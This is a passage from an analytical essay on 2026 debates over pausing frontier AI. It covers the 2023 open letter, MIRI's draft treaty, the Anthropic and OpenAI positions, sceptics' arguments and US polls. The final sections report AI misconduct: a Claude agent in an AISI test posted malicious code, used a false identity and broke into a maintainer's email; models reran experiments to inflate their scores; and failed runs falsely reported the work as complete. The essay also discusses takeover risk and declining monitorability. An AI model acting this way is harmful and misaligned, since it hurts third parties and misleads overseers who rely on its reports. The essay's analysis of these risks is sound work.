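| The company's own promise | To obey US law; nothing specific about its own pace | It expects to slow or pause if others verifiably do |

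OpenAI has the better argument on legitimacy. A pause affects people outside AI companies, and elected governments have a stronger claim to decide for them than a few executives do. Governments can also force an unwilling company to join, which its competitors cannot do.

Anthropic would give a national regulator more power than OpenAI would. On 10 June it published a plan for a testing regime like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft. Under the plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology called this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's evaluator, which can only advise. OpenAI speaks more often of democratic control, but its blueprint lets the company that built a model decide whether to deploy it.

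OpenAI's position also requires little of the company while governments do nothing. Altman said at the G7 that OpenAI would be governed by American law, which already applies to every American company. In September he told Axios that he had expected Congress to establish a basic framework after he first testified in 2023, and that it had not. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that federal review of new models was still voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the rules for it. If only governments should set the pace and they don't, competition will continue to set it. Later that month Altman seemed to accept that a company need not wait, telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

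### Objections over enforcement and membership

*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the G7 should accept the executives' offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should join the companies in writing the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. Otherwise, Brookings argues, companies could steer the process towards technical matters that suit them, such as one set of rules for every market, while governments appeared to be acting. Brookings also wants the standards to cover companies' behaviour, including how they treat competitors that depend on their models and computing power.

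The first change applies more to Hassabis, who had proposed a technical body with the support of the leading labs, than to Altman. In an article published the same day as the commentary, Altman already proposed seats for governments and independent experts, although SiliconANGLE's account of the article does not mention civil society.

On enforcement, Brookings points to two financial bodies. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted and losing some access to financial markets. The Basel Committee sets capital requirements for banks, which national regulators enforce. Neither body can pass laws, but their standards work because breaking them is expensive or because national authorities have made them binding. An AI body might therefore be effective without a treaty or its own inspectors.

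On 21 September, OpenAI published a more detailed plan that bears on this objection, though it was not a direct reply. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the company said its proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. The standards would cover how to measure automated AI research, how to report incidents, and which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. Leaving adoption to national governments resembles the Basel system, but the plan as Constantin describes it has no equivalent of the blacklist. The loss of access that Altman suggested in July could serve as one, but it would put pressure on countries that import AI, and the developers a slowdown most needs to reach are in countries that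 export it.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) criticise Altman's article for not mentioning the UN, whose first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was about to open in Geneva. They argue that AI will still affect jobs, schools and hospitals in countries that build no frontier models, but that a club of powerful states and companies would give those countries no say. They call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with worldwide representation, which would support common testing standards, share information about risks and help poorer countries regulate AI.

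Their agency would be fairer than Altman's forum, but no better at slowing AI. It would not license every model, and they do not propose giving it the power to halt one. Rather than wait for unanimity, they would let a coalition of willing countries start without the United States and China, though they consider both indispensable in the long run. Until those two joined, the agency would have no authority over most frontier AI companies.

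OpenAI has only partly addressed this complaint. Its September plan would build on safety institutes in ten countries, including India and Kenya but not China. Two days after OpenAI published the plan, Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and he asked for standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc. But under OpenAI's plan, CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting, and the UN would have no such role.

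## The argument for stopping now, from the 2023 letter onward

Anthropic and OpenAI want the world to be able to slow or stop frontier AI development when necessary. Supporters of an older campaign think it is already necessary, and that developers should have to show that a more powerful system will be safe before they build it. Under Anthropic's proposal, development continues by default until several rivals have agreed to halt it.

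### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", conditions close to those Anthropic set three years later. But it also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

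During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The rules would have to be strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Developers would also help policymakers set up AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of compute, and settle who pays when AI does harm. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that its request concerned a very small number of developers, and that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

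Besides loss of control, the institute worried about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, and it objected to unelected technology leaders making such decisions for everyone. It pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they used, and the institute quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

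The request had two weaknesses. First, there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". In its answers to questions, the institute referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have told whether a training run exceeded it. The second weakness was the length of the pause. More than three years later, nobody can show that a frontier model is safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so a pause that lasted until the labs met that standard would still be in force.

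### Who signed, and what the labs did

The letter collected 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed it, as his institute, Mila, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk also signed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and it went on to train frontier models.

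No leading lab paused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

The labs' leaders still acknowledged the danger. Two months after the letter, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement does not commit its signatories to any particular action.

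No government imposed a moratorium either. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes soon afterwards. Both steps resemble measures the letter recommended, though it is hard to know how much the letter influenced them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Amodei's objection that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying is reasonable, but it applies to only one use of the proposed pause. The institute also wanted the labs to spend the time building regulators, auditors and a way to track compute, none of which required stronger models. Much of that work remains undone, and it is much of what a coordinated pause would need now.

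### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the text of a treaty with a commentary on each article. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks, but the treaty's working definition is any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

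Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the parties would limit the amount of computation, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers.

- The parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the site. It could use only methods on an approved list.
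- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Developers had already trained models above the treaty's upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models, so the treaty would take away very little that the public already has, but it would set back what companies may train by a couple of years.

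The parties would also ban research that leads to more capable general-purpose AI. This is the most unusual part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the ban with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and anyone could train it without asking permission. Stopping only the large runs would give roughly four years before the limits had to come down, and eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. A single breakthrough could shorten that time, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress.

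The research ban would directly affect few people, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the banned work. They want governments to check on those people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Even if the ban stayed as narrow as they hope, every member country would be monitoring a whole profession.

#### Who would run it

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could act only when its members agreed. Each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day. Other countries would join under these terms, and only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to persuade nearly every other country to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions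 and could then turn to "other means at their disposal".

Chesterman and Hall object that Altman's forum would be a club of powerful states that leaves most of the world without a say, and their objection applies even more strongly here. Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects where frontier AI is built, and that the council could grow. That may be realistic, but it would be hard to ask India or France to accept it.

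#### How long it would last, and what it would exempt

Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest it could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Development would then resume as a globally monitored project. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough.

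The technical body could grant exceptions for activities it considered safe, including safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exceptions could allow training above the upper limit, under supervision.

They acknowledge several drawbacks of stopping. The world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. A system for tracking chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. They consider that last risk smaller than the risk that a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, giving between one and ten people unrivalled power. The comparison has some merit, but it weighs a certain increase in surveillance against a concentration of power that may not happen.

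### Why supporters would not wait

Scher and colleagues wrote their plan before the June essay, but they give three reasons against leaving a pause until later.

No one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for the right moment to stop could mean missing it. A pause is also much easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists, when inspectors need only prevent large training runs. Once one exists, they would have to control every computer that could run it, which would take far more intrusive monitoring. Enforcement also gets harder with time, because more chips spread to more places and governments may start to build secret facilities.

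The second reason is the most damaging to Anthropic's approach because it applies especially to AI that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before such a system exists, since it could find more efficient algorithms and so undo the limits on hardware. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, the pause that Anthropic wants to prepare for is getting harder to carry out every month. But this speedup also counts against the MIRI draft, whose numbers date from the middle of 2025. Its upper limit would now permit more capable models than intended, and a ban on training alone may no longer be sufficient. Scher and colleagues warned that the plan would work only if governments adopted it soon.

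The argument for stopping now depends on a judgement about how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A sceptic could reasonably discount these estimates, because they are opinions based on far less evidence than engineers have when they estimate the risk of a reactor accident. But an uncertain probability is not necessarily a low one, and a developer who wants to go ahead would need some reason to think the risk is small.

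OpenAI hopes that AI will help people solve alignment in time. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that systems that are good enough may be dangerous. They say the approach might work if companies were far more careful than they are today. Neither side can prove its case, because the answer depends on whether AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes a threat, and researchers can find that out only by building more capable systems.

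### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter appeal. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The prohibition would have no time limit and would not cover today's AI models.

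The signatories were an unusual mixture that included AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and counted more than 50,000 names. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015. Anyone can sign, so the total indicates public interest more than expert agreement.

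Russell, who signed both letters, said the 2025 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry that admits its product might cause human extinction. In practice, that demand differs little from a ban or moratorium, because no developer can meet it today.

The statement is harder to apply than the 2023 letter because it leaves open how anyone would recognise that a company had begun to develop superintelligence. A lab could keep training stronger models while maintaining that none of them counted. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap in the MIRI draft, which they present as a description of what the prohibition could look like in practice. They found many restrictions necessary, which suggests that the one-sentence version leaves out a lot.

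The idea reached legislatures within a year. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban. Resistbot's petition *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* asked US senators to co-sponsor one of them, Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Later that month, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act at once and not wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

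Others in the movement have asked for less. A group of popular online video makers signed Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, close to what Altman and Pachocki proposed in June. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cautiously welcomed the new talk of pacing after world leaders discussed it at the United Nations. He added in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

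### What Americans think about the pace

Campaigners often say the public is on their side, and American polls largely support this claim. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In May, a poll by The Economist and YouGov put the share who thought it too fast at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

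The AP-NORC Center conducted the most recent of these polls, interviewing 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it to be faster. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

Public opinion may not have moved much since the first letter. In August 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov survey for an AI policy group preferred to slow AI development, and in March 2026, 66% of Americans in an Ipsos poll said it needed to slow. Both figures appear in the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation. The two polls asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

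People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. The polling firm Verasight asked about a pause directly in the summer of 2025. Its report, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, found that 67% favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% were opposed. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks, which probably increased support. Fox News did mention a drawback when it polled registered voters in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But a "careful approach" is easy to support, and many AI companies would say they already take one.

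In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since someone can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

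None of these questions was about whether the United States should stop if China did not, which is the choice a president would most likely face. The polls are good evidence that a politician who proposed a verified, mutual pause would have domestic support. They are much weaker evidence of whether that support would last once a pause had downsides.

### The three proposals side by side

| | Open letter, March 2023 | MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Anthropic's essay, June 2026 |
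|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the pause should start at once | The treaty's entry into force, whatever AI can do by then | Left for later agreement |
| Scope | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training above set amounts of computation, and research towards more capable general AI | "Frontier AI development", not defined further |
| Duration | At least six months | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | Temporary; the rule for ending it is left open |
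| Verification | Required, but with no method given | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence work | Required; Anthropic will help develop methods |
| Who must act first | All the leading labs together, or governments if they fail | The United States and China | Whoever builds the means of checking, then several labs in several countries |
| What the authors bind themselves to | Nothing; few of the signatories ran an AI lab | Nothing; MIRI trains no frontier models | Anthropic expects to slow or pause if others verifiably do |

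All three proposals are for a collective halt. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they agree with Anthropic on this point. The main disagreement is over what developers should do until the others join. Anthropic is also the only one of the three with anything to give up, so its promise, though hedged, is a greater commitment than a signature.

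### Whether Anthropic's conditions can be met

A critic could accuse Anthropic of offering to stop on terms that it knows nobody can meet. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which compares the task to the slow work of arms control and describes the incentive to cheat as enormous, because whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. A trustworthy way of checking may therefore arrive too late to be useful, and an offer that depends on it would then require nothing of the company.

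Part of this charge fails. Insisting on verification does not show bad faith, because the people who most want AI to stop insist on it too. The Future of Life Institute also wanted a verifiable pause that included every key actor, and MIRI's terms are much more demanding than Anthropic's. Anthropic also does not say that the task is impossible.

Scher and colleagues give some reason to think it is not. A training run may be easy to disguise, but the buildings full of chips it needs are harder to hide, and their draft would give countries 120 days to declare them. On that view, the main obstacle is political will. But this helps Anthropic only in part, because no company can search a rival's data centre or order the rival to register its chips. Governments would have to do that, and the essay does not propose it.

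The more serious complaint is that Anthropic set no deadline and named no fallback. In 2023 the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly. Under the June proposal, if the labs never agree, development can continue without Anthropic breaking its commitment. Six days later, the company proposed giving the US government the power to block deployment, but not training. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by naming a date after which it would ask governments to limit training, whether or not the labs had found a way to trust one another.

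## The argument that the warning is exaggerated

Unlike campaigners for an immediate halt, who think Anthropic asks for too little, some critics think the company worries too much. They accept that AI is changing how people write software and do research, but doubt that it will lead to systems nobody can control. Some also doubt Anthropic's motives, which is a separate question.

### Direct replies to the June essay

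Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't "really see the cause for concern". He thought Anthropic was entertaining the idea of the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence changes everything. He expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and thinks the growing share of AI-written code shows only that the technology is helpful.

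The history of programming supports the argument that the warning is exaggerated. For decades, compilers have produced nearly all machine code by translating human-readable instructions into ones a processor can execute. They made programmers far more productive but never decided what to build. A tool could likewise produce almost all of Anthropic's code without coming any closer to directing the company's research. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a compiler needs exact instructions, while Anthropic reports that Claude can take a vague problem and work out the method. In one case, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it traced the crashes of tens of thousands of training jobs to one obscure setting.

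Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives him some support. It reports that OpenAI said it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, and that the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to it. OpenAI can claim early signs because it defines the term so broadly. Riedl's complaint about how companies use the term is fair, but it gives no reason to think that AI will never build its own successors.

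Milton Mueller wrote a longer reply for the Internet Governance Project (IGP) at the same university. He points out that humanity has survived the three years since the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and says that most of those who predicted extinction now predict the end of human jobs, though American unemployment was only 4.3%. These facts count against anyone who expected disaster by 2026, but they are weak evidence about systems that design their own successors, because no such system exists yet.

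Mueller also rejects the idea that self-improving software would become autonomous and all-powerful, and he thinks the real danger is the militarisation of AI. Two days before the June essay, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models the government should review before release. Mueller argues that Anthropic's account of the risks encourages Washington to treat AI as a weapon in its competition with China. He compares this with the 1970s, when the US government classified encryption as a weapon and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians so it could keep reading their messages. If he is right, an exaggerated warning could do lasting harm by giving the state powers it would not easily give up. But governments could misuse a true warning in the same way, so the risk of misuse is a reason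 to respond carefully but is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

### A transformative technology with slow effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's potential more seriously than Giansiracusa does. Their position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed society, but people didn't treat them as a separate species with its own plans.

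In their November essay, the three authors sort opinion by whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on the world. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics do too, and therefore see slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and institutions against change. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to develop this view.

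They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on advances in capability. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They also want to know whether computer simulation or reformed regulators could safely shorten that delay.

They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by repairing software flaws before attackers can use them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society will need defences that work even when a model's developer has been careless.

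Kapoor and colleagues agree with Anthropic on several points. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement so that society gets early warning of its effects. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object to slowness as an end in itself.

The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly applies better to the wider economy than to AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures, and that delay limits both the good and the harm AI can do there. An AI developer faces few such delays and has a strong commercial reason to adopt its own tools at once. Anthropic fears that people could lose control during AI development, and that might happen before most hospitals have adopted AI tools.

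### The premises of the sceptical case

The critics' doubts about the danger, as opposed to their doubts about Anthropic, make up an argument with three premises:

- AI systems that can carry out research tasks will still lack the judgement to direct research.
- Research depends on chips, experiments and organisations, so AI cannot speed it up without limit.
- People would stay in control of AI even if it progressed much faster.

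Anthropic's most extreme scenario requires all three premises to be false, so a sceptic needs to be right about only one of them. But a warning can be reasonable even if the event is unlikely. If each premise independently had an even chance of being false, all three would be false one time in eight. Few people would ignore that chance of losing control of AI. To show that the warning is exaggerated, a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that at least one premise is true.

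### Whether AI is acquiring research judgement

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent, which means it could use a computer and act on its own. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

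The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

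Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that they are known for their position in this debate. They recruited collaborators, not all of whom shared it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), by a separate group at the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a similar result. The researchers asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Fable 5 still fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that carrying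 out an idea can be as hard for these models as having one, which counts against Anthropic's claim that Claude excels at execution.

#### Anthropic's reply

In a section headed "What if we're wrong?", Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement. Favaro and Clark reply, as Clark does in his newsletter, that most progress is routine. They quote Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argue that AI is automating the perspiration. On this view, progress depends largely on how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly.

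Anthropic also offers some evidence that the models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, compared the models' suggestions with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments in which the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model with this record is worth consulting but shouldn't direct the research.

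Anthropic's most impressive research result came from a problem with a clear score. The company asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models they could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

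In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training that rewards answers a program can check. Like Hassabis, he doubts that success on such tasks carries over easily to the rest of research. He argues that this success does not show that models are improving at the other things they would need to improve themselves.

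The dispute therefore depends on how much of AI research can be measured by a score that agents can try to improve. Training speed and running costs can be measured this way, and AI as Normal Technology accepts that agents have already brought rapid progress on both. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such progress would be enough for an intelligence explosion, but they list this as a question researchers still need to answer.

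The sceptics are largely right that the models in these tests have weak judgement, but it is riskier to assume that future models will share this weakness. Developers have released stronger models since, and Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" even though they found the results underwhelming. Anthropic also argues that even if models don't acquire judgement, people could supply it while AI did nearly everything else.

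### Physical and organisational limits

An AI with excellent judgement would still need chips to run its experiments and time for them to finish. AI as Normal Technology adds that some kinds of progress may require data from the physical world, and that other obstacles may not become apparent until AI reaches them. For instance, few people worried about electricity for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

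Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to argue that even a hundredfold speedup of some tasks might do little to speed up research overall. If AI made half of the work a hundred times faster, for example, research would go only about twice as fast. But the law supports the sceptics only if a large part of the work is hard to automate. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow a far larger gain.

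In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam asks whether even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway improvement. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates from current data that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, partly because each advance takes more resources than the last.

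A simple model shows what such an estimate would imply. In it, each unit of improvement in AI enables AI to produce *k* further units. One unit of improvement from human effort then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. The process sustains itself only when *k* reaches 1. If the feedback is now 5 to 10 times too weak for that, *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to what people achieve. If *k* rose to 0.5, however, the feedback would double what people achieve, and at 0.9 the total would be ten times as large. AI development could therefore become very fast without becoming an explosion in the strict sense.

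A lack of variety may be another limit. Agents that run on the same model tend to think alike, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites some evidence for this: teams of agents did worse than their best member, and research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. Developers might overcome this by combining different models or keeping people in the process, though people would slow it down.

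These limits are a strong argument against a leap to superintelligence within days or weeks. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) also thought that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a sudden takeoff. Yet he expected a year or more of rapid progress, and Naam expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Regulators would not have much time under either forecast. Anthropic thinks people will most likely still direct the research and bottlenecks will still slow it, so its case for preparing a pause does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

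### Whether people would stay in control

The sceptics' most important premise is that speed alone does not put a technology beyond human control. If it is true, rapid self-improvement could be disruptive without being catastrophic. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and processors have become enormously faster, but people can still switch them off. Developers decide which systems a model can reach, and they can test it before release and withdraw it afterwards. Faster AI research could also produce better safety methods, as Anthropic concedes.

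Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano challenged this view at a series of public lectures in Toronto in November. Christiano helped invent the standard technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". Both men think current training rewards a model for a high score, which it can sometimes earn without pursuing the goal its developers intended. A processor has no aims of its own, so the history of faster computers may be a poor guide to AI. Hinton compared human oversight of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

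Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts it at about 10% for the coming year, and says AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also expects AI itself to speed up progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

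A sceptic doesn't have to accept these numbers. Christiano has worked on the problem for years and his view deserves consideration, but there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a probability, and he himself found it hard to say how high the risk was. His warning does show that some people who know the technology well have serious doubts about controlling it, which refutes the claim that only the ignorant or self-interested worry.

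His example is better evidence than his estimate. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a false identity to argue that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. A sceptic can answer that researchers discovered this and that one incident is far from a takeover, but that answer depends on people continuing to catch such behaviour.

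In December, AISI reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. Developers often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested how well such monitoring could catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in new models, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

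The finding that models are becoming harder to monitor does not show that people are about to lose control, because those models may still behave well and developers may find better ways to monitor them. But the sceptics' claim that people would stay in control depends on oversight improving roughly as fast as the models do, and in these tests oversight was getting worse.

Some of the sceptics' own evidence also gives cause for concern. In the Epoch AI experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their internal reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test of ten models in one coding tool, in which three-quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.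 These failures show that AI is not ready to do research alone, but they would also be dangerous in a system building its own successor, because its developers would rely on its reports.

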